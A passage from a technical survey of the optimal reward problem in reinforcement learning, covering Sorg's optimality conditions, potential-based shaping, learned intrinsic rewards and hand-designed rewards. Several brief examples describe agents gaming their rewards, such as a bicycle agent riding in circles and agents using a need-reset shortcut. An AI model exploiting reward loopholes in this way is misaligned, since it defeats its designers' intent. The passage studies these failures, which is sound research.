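| Taxi | Simulated journeys, correct model given | Below about 4 ms |

These times depend on the computers of 2012, but the existence of a crossover is more informative because it fits the result for planning depth. In the small corridor world, an ordinary agent that looks eleven steps ahead already acts optimally, so any time spent looking for a better reward would be wasted.

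When the tree-search agents had to learn their own models, those with a critic did better at every setting, partly because their rewards made them explore persistently, which improved their models faster. The ordinary agents explored only by taking a random action one time in ten. A designer could have given them a better way to explore without changing the reward, so these results are weaker evidence for searching over rewards than the results from agents that were given a model.

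The taxi problem shows that a critic can also fail. A taxi has to pick up a passenger at one of four places and take them to another. No single reward is useful for the whole trip, and AtEase, which looks for one reward to use everywhere, did poorly. A critic that used Q-learning to choose a different reward in each state did well, in effect giving the taxi a series of subgoals. But when the actor also had to learn its own model, the Q-learning critic did poorly too. Bratman and colleagues suggest that changes in the actor interfered with the critic's learning.

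The largest test was the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on the standard board. The agent played 30,000 games per trial against a fixed opponent, and the critic learned a weight for a piece on each of the 64 squares. At the deepest setting, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per move compared with an ordinary agent with the same settings. The agent with a critic still scored higher than ordinary agents that used the same time per move, because its rewards let it choose better moves from fewer and shorter simulated games.

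Processor time per decision doesn't measure all the work of finding a reward, because the researchers also had to choose what the reward could depend on and set the critic's learning rate. Some of their choices gave the agent useful hints, such as the distance to the food. An ordinary planner could use the same information to evaluate the positions where its search stops, as chess programs do. Sorg compared the two uses in his dissertation and found that learning a reward worked better than learning to evaluate those final positions, with several planners and in both Othello and a marble maze.

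## When the best reward is the fitness function itself

A bird that can see the worm and plan eight steps ahead already eats as much as any bird could, so a different reward cannot help it. This suggests that a perfect agent should have the designer's fitness function as its reward. Under precise conditions, the fitness-based reward is one of the optimal rewards, so replacing it gains nothing. Replacing it need not do harm either, because it is almost never the only optimal reward. For example, a perfect agent behaves the same if the designer doubles every reward.

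### Three conditions and a proof

The fitness-based reward r_F is optimal if the following hold:

1. Fitness is a sum of rewards that the agent can compute, so that F(h) = Σ r_F(h_t), where h_t is the history up to step t and the sum runs over the whole lifetime.
2. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of that same sum, over the same lifetime and without discounting.
3. The agent succeeds. With r_F as its reward, it achieves the highest expected sum of any behaviour that some reward in the reward space could produce in it.

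A behaviour here is a rule for choosing an action based on the history so far. It cannot use facts the agent has not observed, such as which environment the designer drew. The expectation averages over the distribution of environments.

For the proof, let π_r be the agent's behaviour with reward r, let Π be the set of all such behaviours, and let J(r) be expected fitness, as before. Then for any reward r,

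$$J(r) = \mathbb{E}[F(h)\mid \pi_r] \;\le\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}[F(h)\mid\pi] \;=\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_F(h_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] \;=\; J(r_F)$$

The inequality holds because π_r is in Π. The next step replaces fitness with the sum of rewards, and the last step holds because the agent maximises that sum. So no reward gives higher expected fitness than r_F.

The same argument works for a nearly perfect agent. If the agent with r_F falls short of the best expected sum by ε, no other reward can raise its fitness by more than ε. A designer who can estimate this shortfall can therefore also estimate the most that a better reward could gain.

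The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A bird that does not plan acts at random whatever its reward, so every reward is optimal for it, including the fitness-based one.

The third condition also depends on the reward space. Suppose an agent always finds the best rule for choosing an action from its current observation alone. The agent meets the condition if its reward can depend only on that observation. But if the designer adds the bonus for actions not taken recently, the agent can use the memory behind that bonus to search in ways that no such rule could match, and the fitness-based reward may no longer be optimal.

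### Exploring without a bonus

An agent can meet the conditions without knowing its environment in advance. Suppose it lives for ten steps and chooses between two food sources on each step. The familiar source always gives 0.5. The unfamiliar source gives 1 on every step in one environment out of five, and nothing in the others.

An agent that stays with the familiar source collects 5. If it tries the unfamiliar source first and goes back when it finds nothing, it collects 10 with probability 0.2 and 4.5 with probability 0.8, for an average of 5.6. An agent that maximises its expected total therefore explores even without a bonus for doing so. If it had fewer than four steps to live, it would correctly stay with the familiar source.

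Researchers call an agent Bayes-optimal if it does this calculation exactly. It has to work out how each possible observation would change its beliefs, and what it would then do. Sorg notes that this is intractable in general. An agent needs less computation if it plans in one averaged model of all the environments it might be in. In the example, the averaged model gives the unfamiliar source a value of 0.2 per step, so the agent never tries it.

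Sorg corrects for this with a bonus based on the variance of the agent's beliefs, which is large for actions whose results are uncertain and shrinks as the agent learns. The bonus helps because the agent cannot do the full calculation. In the example, any bonus above 0.3 makes the agent try the unfamiliar source once, which removes all uncertainty about it. Sorg proves that an agent with a suitably scaled bonus explores efficiently, and he gives a bound on how much experience it needs. Sorg and colleagues cite a similar result from 2009, in which Kolter and Ng show that an agent whose bonus depends on how rarely it has tried an action catches up with a Bayes-optimal agent in polynomial time.

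An agent that calculates perfectly from a wrong belief can also need a bonus. If it believed the unfamiliar source was good in only one environment out of twenty, it would expect about 4.8 from trying that source and would stay with the familiar one. So the agent's initial beliefs also have to match the environment distribution.

### Six types of agent

In 2010, Sorg and colleagues defined six types of agent to compare what a designer gains from a better reward with what they gain from better settings. "Settings" here means everything about the agent except its reward, from the learning rate to the whole architecture.

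| Reward | Settings the designer usually uses | Best settings the designer can build | Best settings without any limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | A | B | C |
| Best in the reward space | D | E | F |

If each letter also stands for the agent's expected fitness, then

$$A \le B \le C \le F, \qquad A \le D \le E \le F, \qquad B \le E$$

Moving right or down in the table never lowers fitness, because the designer keeps all the earlier options and gains new ones. This alone does not determine how C compares with E. Sorg and colleagues' main claim is that B < E ≤ C in many environments, so a better reward recovers some of the fitness lost to the designer's limits.

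They also conjecture, in the printed paper, that "there is no performance difference between E and F". Taken literally, this would mean that a good reward makes up for every limit on the agent. Their experiments suggest otherwise, since even with the best reward they found, the bird that could not see the worm ate less than the agent without limits.

The stated reason for the conjecture is that an unlimited agent can already maximise the fitness-based return, so it doesn't need a different reward. This suggests that C equals F, not that E does. In the dissertation, Sorg drops the first column of the table, relabels the other four agents A to D, and writes that B and D perform equally well. Those two are C and F in the 2010 table, so the "E" in the printed conjecture is almost certainly a slip.

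With the letters corrected, the conjecture follows from the definitions. Sorg and colleagues define the unlimited set of agents as every possible mapping from histories to actions, so some mapping in that set does whatever agent F does. The designer can use that mapping in an agent whose official reward is the fitness-based one, so C is at least as good as F. F is also at least as good as C, so the two are equally good.

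This proof is short because it allows an agent whose program ignores its reward. The optimal reward problem normally assumes that the agent uses its reward to guide its behaviour. If the designer can only choose among agents that pursue their reward, C equals F when one of them meets the three conditions above. But the equality can fail if, for example, all of these agents discount future reward.

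When C equals F, the gain from a better reward can never exceed the loss from the designer's limits, because E − B ≤ C − B. In the world with the hidden worm, if we treat the bird's settings as the only ones available, the best reward recovered about 65 per cent of that loss.

Sorg concludes that a better reward helps less as the set of available agents grows. This is true once the designer can build agents close to C, but the benefit doesn't necessarily shrink steadily before then. In the planning-depth experiment, it was largest at intermediate depths.

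### Rewards that tie with the fitness function

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number, so a perfect agent's choice doesn't change. Adding a constant c to every reward adds cT to the total for a lifetime of T steps, which doesn't change the choice either if the agent cannot change T.

Adding a constant to every reward matters if the agent can finish early. In the Acrobot task, the fitness-based reward is −1 per step until the tip of the arm crosses a line. If the designer added 2 to every reward, each step would earn 1, and a perfect agent would keep the tip from ever crossing the line.

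In the Boxes experiment, every fitness-based reward that Singh and colleagues tried is the simple one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A perfect agent would get the same fitness from all of them, so any difference in fitness comes from the limits of the Q-learning agent.

Potential-based shaping produces a much larger set of ties. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proposed adding a reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

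$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the agent's discount factor. Without discounting, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount if it returns.

Rewarding an agent for progress can go wrong if it isn't also penalized for losing that progress. Sorg recounts a 1998 example in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction, but at first no penalty for travelling in the wrong one, and it rode in circles. If the bonus were based on a potential that rises towards the goal, riding in a circle would earn nothing.

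To see why shaping doesn't change the best policy, add up the extra rewards over a life of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so those terms cancel. The agent has no control over its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the agent acts forever, future rewards are discounted and the potential is bounded, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

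In a finite life, the term for the last state remains. With γ = 0.99, its weight is about 0.37 after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. Without discounting, it keeps its full weight however long the agent lives. For example, suppose the potential is 2 beside the fish and 0 everywhere else, and on its last step the agent can either eat something worth 1 where it stands or move next to the fish. Shaping adds a reward of 2 for the move, so the agent moves instead of eating.

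The designer can prevent this by making the potential zero at the end of the agent's life. The potential must then depend on time, an extension that the course notes *Reward Shaping* attribute to Devlin and Kudenko in 2012. The notes trace the basic result to Porteus in 1975. The cancellation would still work if the potential depended on the whole history, so shaping also preserves the best behaviour of an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in.

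Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The choice between near and far shows why. With the fitness-based reward, the planner that looks two steps ahead values "far" at 3(1 − p) and "near" at 1. Its choice stays the same with any bonus for "far" above −1.4 if p is 0.2, and with any bonus below 0.7 if p is 0.9. A designer who knows that p is one of these two values can therefore use any bonus between −1.4 and 0.7. But if p could be anything, only a bonus of zero is safe, because even a tiny bonus can reverse the right choice when p is close enough to 2/3.

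### Shaping and the starting values of a Q-learner

Rewards that serve a perfect agent equally well can produce very different fitness in a limited one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with potential Φ behaves just like one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s.

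The proof compares the two learners after the same experience. Let Q be the table of the learner with shaping. By assumption, the other learner's table has so far stayed equal to Q(s, a) + Φ(s). When both take action a in state s, receive r and arrive in s′, the learner without shaping changes its entry in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

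Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can move outside the maximum. The expression then becomes

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The learner with shaping makes this same change, so the difference between the tables stays constant after every step. That difference is equal for all the actions in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest entry. Wiewiora notes that the result covers nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, including taking a random action with a small probability.

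A potential of 5 in every state gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 on every step, so subtracting 0.05 from every reward has the same effect on a Q-learner as starting its table at 5.

A poorly chosen potential can therefore also slow learning severely without changing the best policy. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent has to reach a goal, the time it takes to first get there can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. In deterministic environments with optimistic starting values, this time grows only polynomially.

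A fixed potential does not depend on what the learner already knows. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes a proof about leading a learner towards good actions in stages, using rewards that the designer updates as the learner's policy changes. The learner starts by choosing all actions equally often, and after each update it chooses only among the actions with the highest reward. The first reward gives the worst action the lowest value allowed and every other action the highest, so the learner drops the worst action. The next reward gives the two worst actions the lowest value and the rest the highest, and so on. The proof does not compare the learner's lifetime fitness under these rewards with its lifetime fitness under the fitness-based reward.

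### When the best shaping reward is not enough

Shaping can completely correct a planner whose only fault is that it doesn't look far enough ahead. Let V*(s) be the discounted return that a perfect agent would expect from state s. With V* as the potential, the best action in each state has an expected immediate shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative expected reward. A planner that looks one step ahead will then act perfectly. But a designer who knows V* has already solved the planning problem.

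Sorg proves that shaping with a potential L is equivalent to adding an estimate L(s) for the state where the planner's search stops, as chess programs do. The two totals differ only by L of the starting state, by the same cancellation as before. Neither method can distinguish between two routes with the same starting state, final state and number of steps, but a general reward can, by giving more reward for passing through one intermediate state than another.

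This matters when the planner makes mistakes inside its search. Sparse Sampling, one of the planners Sorg tested, tries only a few random outcomes for each action, so its estimates are noisy. They also tend to be too high, because it picks the highest one at each stage. UCT, another of these planners, estimates an action's value by averaging the results of many simulated runs, and the bad moves in early runs distort the average. These errors arise throughout the search, so a better estimate of the final state's value cannot fully correct them.

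Sorg compared learned general rewards with learned shaping rewards in a marble maze, a 5 by 5 grid with eight pits. A move fails one time in five and sends the agent sideways, and a pit sends it back to the start. With Sparse Sampling limited to two outcomes per action, the general rewards did better at every planning depth. Even a planner that used the true V* did worse looking three steps ahead than one, because looking further ahead added more sampling errors than it removed.

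He also tested UCT in a version of the maze where moves never fail. General rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth. When the planner looked five steps ahead, a potential learned for that planner also did better than V*. So the best potential can also depend on the agent, not just on the environment.

The general rewards in the maze had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, while the shaping rewards had only one per state, so some of the general rewards' advantage could have come from this extra freedom. The Othello comparison was stricter, because both rewards used the same 64 weights, one for each square of the board. The only difference was that shaping subtracted the score of the previous position. The general reward was no better than shaping when the planner looked two moves ahead, but at sixteen moves it beat every shaping reward Sorg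 tried.

### A perfect planner that discounts

An agent can calculate perfectly and still need a different reward because it maximises the wrong sum. Suppose it can have 1 unit of food now or 3 units after 120 steps, and the designer counts all food equally. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent values the later food at

$$3 \times 0.99^{120} \approx 0.90$$

It therefore takes the 1, and the designer loses 2 units of fitness. If the wait were 109 steps or fewer, the agent would choose correctly despite discounting.

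Raising the reward for the later food from 3 to 4 solves the problem, because the agent then values that food at about 1.20. Dividing the reward at step t by 0.99^t is a more general solution, because it cancels the discount exactly. The agent needs a clock to do this, and by step 1,000 its rewards would be about 23,000 times their original size, which could cause trouble for a real learning algorithm.

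The designer could also change the discount factor. At 0.995, the agent would value the later food at about 1.64 and wait for it. But Sorg points out that the way an agent adds up its rewards is often a fixed part of its architecture. It can also be useful for the agent to discount differently from its designer. The designer of Sorg's foraging birds counts worms per step without discounting, but the birds discount at 0.99. This makes a bird with a limited planning depth go for a worm promptly instead of leaving it until the end of its plan.

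### Fitness that a reward on states cannot express

The proof also assumed that the agent can compute rewards that add up to the fitness. Rewards that depend on the whole history can always do so, but most agents use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, treats a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories, and shows that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

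One example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. A reward that makes both of them optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that take the same action everywhere are also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude them. Another example is a grid world in which the agent may go in any direction, provided it always goes in the same one.

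Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable Markov reward exists and constructs one if it does. They ran it on random tasks, each defined by a set of acceptable policies, in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

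These results use a stricter standard than the optimal reward problem. They require a reward that makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one, whereas the optimal reward problem only requires the agent to gain high fitness. In the grid world, a reward of 1 for moving north and 0 for anything else makes the agent always go north. The agent then achieves maximum fitness, even though the reward does not express the whole task, since always going south is also acceptable but earns 0.

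In other cases, restricting the designer to a Markov reward lowers the agent's fitness. Suppose there is one state, the agent chooses left or right twice, and its fitness is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they are the same. If one action has a higher reward, the agent chooses it twice and its fitness is 0. The best Markov reward is the same for both actions, since an agent that breaks ties at random then makes two different choices half the time. If the designer adds the previous choice to the state, a reward for switching raises expected fitness from 0.5 to 1. Abel and colleagues suggest using their algorithm to find out when a state leaves out something the task requires.

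### Wrong rewards and more capable agents

A limited agent can benefit from a reward that would mislead a better agent, such as the reward for height in the Acrobot task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a related problem, in which the designer can describe the true reward only imperfectly. According to one of its theorems, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless that reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. According to another, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some imperfect reward leads to better results than at present, however little information the designer can convey.

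The baseline in that paper is the current level of performance, not what the same agent would achieve using the true reward. The theorems therefore don't show that limited agents should have a reward other than the fitness function.

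## Rewards learned across many lives by neural agents

The rewards for the foraging birds and the early grid worlds consisted of a few numbers, which researchers found mostly by trying combinations. Larger rewards have too many combinations for this to work. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead used a neural network as the reward and trained it over many simulated lives to find out what kinds of knowledge a reward can hold.

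### How the parts fit the formal statement

Each life consists of many episodes, which are separate attempts at the same task. The agent is a policy-gradient learner whose policy is a neural network that takes the current state and gives a probability for each action. Learning raises the probabilities of actions that led to more reward than expected. The policy starts every life with random weights, so the agent carries nothing over from earlier lives.

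Zheng and colleagues write the designer's problem as maximising

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim \Theta,\; \mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\eta(\tau \mid \theta_0)}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]\Big]$$

η is the weights of the reward network, θ₀ is the agent's random starting weights, and 𝒯 is a task drawn from the distribution p(𝒯). τ is the history of the life, and G^life is the sum of the task's own rewards over all episodes of that life. The equation is the same as the 2010 one, with G^life as the fitness, the tasks as the environments, and the agent's random starting weights written out.

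The reward network is recurrent, with an internal memory that it updates at every step. Its input is the whole life so far, including the states, actions, task rewards and episode endings. Its output is the agent's reward for that step, and the agent learns only from this output. Because the task reward is among the inputs, the network could learn to copy it, so the reward space contains the fitness-based reward or something very close to it.

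The designer's sum is also discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so task rewards more than a few hundred steps after an action count for little. A hundred steps cover at least ten episodes in some test worlds but only one unsuccessful episode in others.

### Finding the reward by gradient

The reward's weights affect fitness only through the agent's policy. A program can therefore calculate how fitness changes with the policy and how the policy changes with the weights, combine the two, and adjust the weights slightly to raise fitness. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues introduced a method that improves a reward in this way during a single agent's life, the first to do so as far as they knew.

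Their agents were planners, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' version the reward changes the policy through learning. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to trace a reward's effect through them all, so the researchers traced it through five and trained a second recurrent network to estimate the return from the rest of the life. They ran 64 lives in parallel and adjusted the reward network 200,000 times. With the settings they list for one of their smaller worlds, this comes to about 256 million steps, or more than half a million full lives.

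This calculation requires the gradient of the agent's policy, which a Q-learning agent doesn't have. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out the same restriction in a 2018 method by Zheng, Oh and Singh, and derives an approximate update that works with any reinforcement learning agent.

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward network for each of four worlds:

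| World | What differs between lives | What changes within a life | Episodes per life | Most steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Location of a hidden goal | Nothing | 200 | 100 |
| Random ABC | Values of three objects | Nothing | 50 | 10 |
| Key-Box | Values of three boxes | Positions of the agent, key and boxes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Non-stationary ABC | Only the agent's starting policy | Objects A and C swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | 10 |

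They then gave each learned reward to new agents and compared them with agents that learned from the task reward alone. One version of the task-reward agent learned to maximise the return of each episode, and another the return of its whole life. Two more comparison agents received the task reward plus a bonus, which was either a reward for reaching rarely visited states or a curiosity reward, called ICM, based on a learned model of the environment. They reported learning curves averaged over 30 runs.

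In Empty Rooms, the agent starts in one of four connected rooms and has to find an invisible goal. An episode ends when it reaches the goal. Agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the task reward or the bonus for rare states. Until the agent found the goal, the learned reward favoured places it hadn't visited. After that, the reward favoured going straight back to the goal, because each life had only one. The two bonuses continued to draw the agent elsewhere.

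In Random ABC, an episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects in a 5 by 5 room. At the start of each life, the value of A is drawn between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The researchers wrote a near-optimal strategy by hand, which visits A in the first episode, C in the second and the better of the two from then on. Agents with the learned reward performed nearly as well as this strategy, although they also had to learn how to walk to the objects.

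Key-Box puts the three values in boxes that the agent can open only after picking up a key, which is worth nothing. The environment has more than three billion possible states. Agents with the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost optimally. Like the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty, the learned reward could encourage a necessary first step that has no fitness value of its own.

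In Non-stationary ABC, A is worth 1 and C is worth −1 until they swap. Agents with the learned reward recovered from each swap faster than the others. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for going to the object that was still best turned negative. This made the agent's choices more random, so it had less to unlearn when the values changed. However, the paper's appendix describes the same starting values and timetable for every life, so the network could have memorized when the swaps happen. The result shows that a reward can prepare an agent for a scheduled change, but the experiment didn't test changes at unpredictable times.

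The four comparison agents are a weak standard because none of them benefits from earlier lives, whereas the reward network was trained on a great many. Their failures show how hard the tasks are for a new learner, but not that a reward is the best place to store knowledge from earlier lives.

### What a reward can do with a memory of the life so far

Random ABC shows why the reward needs to depend on what happened earlier in the agent's life. If the reward depends only on which object the agent reaches and is the same in every life, the best such reward sends the agent to C every time, because C is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for A and −0.25 for B. The agent then collects at most 12.5 on average over 50 episodes. An agent that tries A, then C, and then keeps to the better one collects an average of 0 and 0.25 in the first two episodes and about 0.40 in each later episode, for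 a total of about 19.

A reward that depends on the history can produce this second kind of behaviour. Zheng and colleagues give an example where A is worth 0.2 and C is worth 0.1. In the first episode, the learned reward was highest for going to A. In the second, it was highest for C if the agent had already tried A, and for A if it had tried C. From the third episode on, it was highest for A. Going to A was therefore rewarded at first as exploration, and later only because A had turned out to be better.

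The agent could not have done this alone, because its policy takes only the current state as input and has no record of earlier episodes. The reward network keeps that record and changes the policy through learning. The bonus that helped the bird find hidden worms worked in a similar way, but its designers chose what it would store, whereas Zheng and colleagues' network had to learn this.

They tested this explanation by removing the memory, so that the reward depended only on the current step. Performance fell sharply, which they attribute to all four worlds requiring some information from the past. They then kept the memory but trained the reward to maximise the return of the current episode instead of the whole life. This did worse in every world except Empty Rooms. In Random ABC, visiting A lowers the current episode's return if A turns out to be negative, so training on that return alone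 penalises the exploration. In Empty Rooms, finding the goal raises the return of the same episode, which probably explains the exception.

Designers can also write rewards of this kind by hand. *MAGE* (2026) trains language-model agents that attempt a task several times in succession. At the end of episode *n*, the agent's reward is

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})$$

where R(τ_n) is the task reward from that episode and R(τ₀) is zero. Over N episodes these differences add up to R(τ_N), because all the earlier terms cancel. Apart from discounting, early failures therefore cost the agent nothing if its last attempt succeeds. That suits a designer who cares about the final attempt, but not one who counts every episode, as Zheng and colleagues do. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an optional scheme in which some episodes are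 for exploration and earn no reward, so the agent learns only from how well it does in the others.

### Storing the knowledge in the policy instead

Zheng and colleagues also compared their reward with two methods that pass a policy from life to life. MAML finds starting weights from which a policy can adapt to a new task in a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy that has a memory of its whole life, so it can explore and adapt without changing its weights.

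RL² did better than the learned reward, which did better than MAML. The RL² agent can already walk around the grid when its life begins, while an agent with the learned reward starts with random movements and has to learn everything again. By the end of their lives, the two performed about equally well. Zheng and colleagues say they did not set out to show that knowledge is better stored in rewards than in policies. For an agent that will keep the same body and learning rule, this comparison favours storing it in the policy.

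A policy with memory may not need a reward for exploring. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained such policies without an incentive to explore. In a problem with three options of unknown value, they collected more reward than two standard exploration methods. They explored only when the same environment recurred often enough for the information to be useful later, and when their memory was long enough to retain it. This fits the earlier argument that an agent able to maximise its total reward over a whole life explores without a bonus.

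### Giving the reward to a different agent

The learned reward had an advantage when the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues gave the reward they had trained in Random ABC to three kinds of new agent, and it was useful to all of them. The first had its left and right actions swapped, as well as its up and down actions. The second had four extra actions for moving diagonally. The third learned by Q-learning instead of by policy gradient.

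When Zheng and colleagues reversed the actions for MAML and RL², both did poorly because their policies had learned which action led where. Neither policy could be used at all with extra actions or a different learning rule. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to rewards capturing what the agent should do and policies capturing how to do it. Their learned reward responded to changes in the agent's state, regardless of which action caused them.

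An optimal reward for one agent need not be useful to another, but these tests suggest that much of it can be if it depends on facts about the tasks. In Random ABC, A and C are worth trying whatever the agent's actions are called. The reward also depended on which object the agent had already visited, not just on the number of episodes, so it could keep encouraging a slow learner to explore for longer. The rewards for the Dark Room and Windy worlds had also carried over, but to a new environment rather than a new agent.

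The tests do not show that the same reward was optimal for each new agent. Zheng and colleagues compared the Q-learning agent with one given the task reward, but not with one given a reward trained for Q-learning, so the loss from using another agent's reward is unknown. The new agents also shared the old one's main limit, since none could remember earlier episodes. The tests were run only in Random ABC, and the reward in Non-stationary ABC would probably depend more on the agent, because it should start discouraging the old choice longer before a swap if the agent unlearns slowly.

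### Searches over many environments in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still search for rewards by trying every combination. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) tests 312,130 rewards in each of two kinds of environment. The agent lives 300 lives with each reward, each in a newly drawn environment, and the reward's score is the average number of steps the agent spends at the food. That is about 94 million lives for each kind of environment.

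In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to propose rewards. Each proposed reward is a formula that combines four scores: one for completing the task, and three for the quality of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of an attempt. A larger language model then learns from the proposed reward, and its success on separate validation tasks becomes the small model's reward. Fitness here is performance after training, so the time spent learning doesn't count against a reward.

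One version of the method uses a single reward throughout training, while the other divides training into several rounds, each with its own reward. Using several rounds is a simple way to let the reward depend on the learner's age. The table gives success rates on household tasks in ALFWorld and elementary science tasks in ScienceWorld, both text-based simulations. Neither the search nor the training used the new kinds of task.

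| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | ALFWorld, new kinds | ScienceWorld, familiar kinds | ScienceWorld, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Plain average of the four scores | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| One reward found by search | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| One found reward per round | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

The searched rewards did better than rewarding task success alone in every case, and the advantage carried over to new kinds of task. In ScienceWorld, changing the reward between rounds made a very large difference on familiar tasks but hardly any on new ones, so what agents learned from the later rewards there was specific to the tasks used in the search.

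*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* tests a reward found by search on a new task and with a new action. The tasks are grid puzzles with keys and doors. Four events each satisfy a simulated need: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The agent is rewarded for the reduction in need. The needs return to the same level at the start of every episode, so the reward doesn't depend on what happened in earlier episodes. The search scored each reward by the learner's average success rate over all of training, which includes the time spent learning, as the 2010 equation does.

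On a puzzle that the search had not used, agents with the selected reward had an average success rate of 0.457 over training, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone and 0.064 with a bonus for novelty. Only 4 of the 20 agents with the selected reward solved the puzzle reliably by the end. All 20 did with a handmade reward that singled out the key and the locked door, so the selected reward helped but was far from the best possible.

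The researcher then added an action to one of the original puzzles that set all the agent's needs to zero. Using it earned the agent the reward for satisfying those needs without picking up a key or opening a door. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone. The diagonal moves in Random ABC had been harmless because they only gave the agent another way to reach the same objects, but the reset action let it collect the reward without making progress on the task. The search had not selected against rewards that allowed this shortcut because the action did not exist when the search was run.

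### Searching for the learning rule instead

A designer can also keep the reward fixed and search for a better way to learn from it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for an entire update rule, covering what an agent predicts and how it learns from its predictions. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for their article in *Nature*, describes a much larger search of this kind.

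In the 2025 system, agents receive their rewards from the environment as usual. A shared neural network defines the loss function that each agent reduces when it updates its policy and predictions. The researchers run a large population of agents in different environments and use the gradient of the agents' performance to adjust the shared network.

In Sorg's joint problem, the designer chooses both a reward R and an agent with settings θ. Zheng and colleagues keep the learning rule fixed and search over R, whereas Oh and colleagues keep R fixed and search over the part of θ that determines how the agent learns. The two searches have overlapping effects, because a reward influences a learner only through the learner's updates. Zheng and colleagues classify their method as a way of learning an update rule in which only the reward can vary.

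Discovered rules and learned rewards are useful in different places, however. The 2025 team trained their first rule on 57 Atari games and then used it, without further adjustment, in two other sets of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They trained a second rule on all three sets and tested both rules in three more games, including NetHack. The rules worked with very different observations and actions, and with larger agents than those in the search. A reward that directs an agent to A and then to C would be no use in an Atari game. But a Q-learning agent can use that reward and keep its own learning rule, which it would have to replace to adopt a discovered one.

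## Rewards chosen by hand

Most designers write a reward, train an agent with it, watch what the agent does and then change the reward, rather than evolving the reward or training it by gradient. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) recounts how a team at Sony trained a program to race in the video game Gran Turismo by rewarding it for progress around the track. When the program was behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow, because it could collect the reward that way without risking a collision. The team then added a reward for overtaking.

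A designer who works this way does the outer search of the optimal reward problem by hand, trying a few candidate rewards instead of thousands.

### Thirty experts in Hungry-Thirsty

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people do this search. They came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. The reward again consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The first twelve participants worked on the original 6 by 6 grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the others a 4 by 4 grid.

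The participants had an exact fitness function, since they knew that the agent's score was the number of steps it spent without hunger. The ten with the best agents would earn a $10 bonus. Participants chose the agent's settings as well as its reward, so they were working on what Sorg calls the joint problem.

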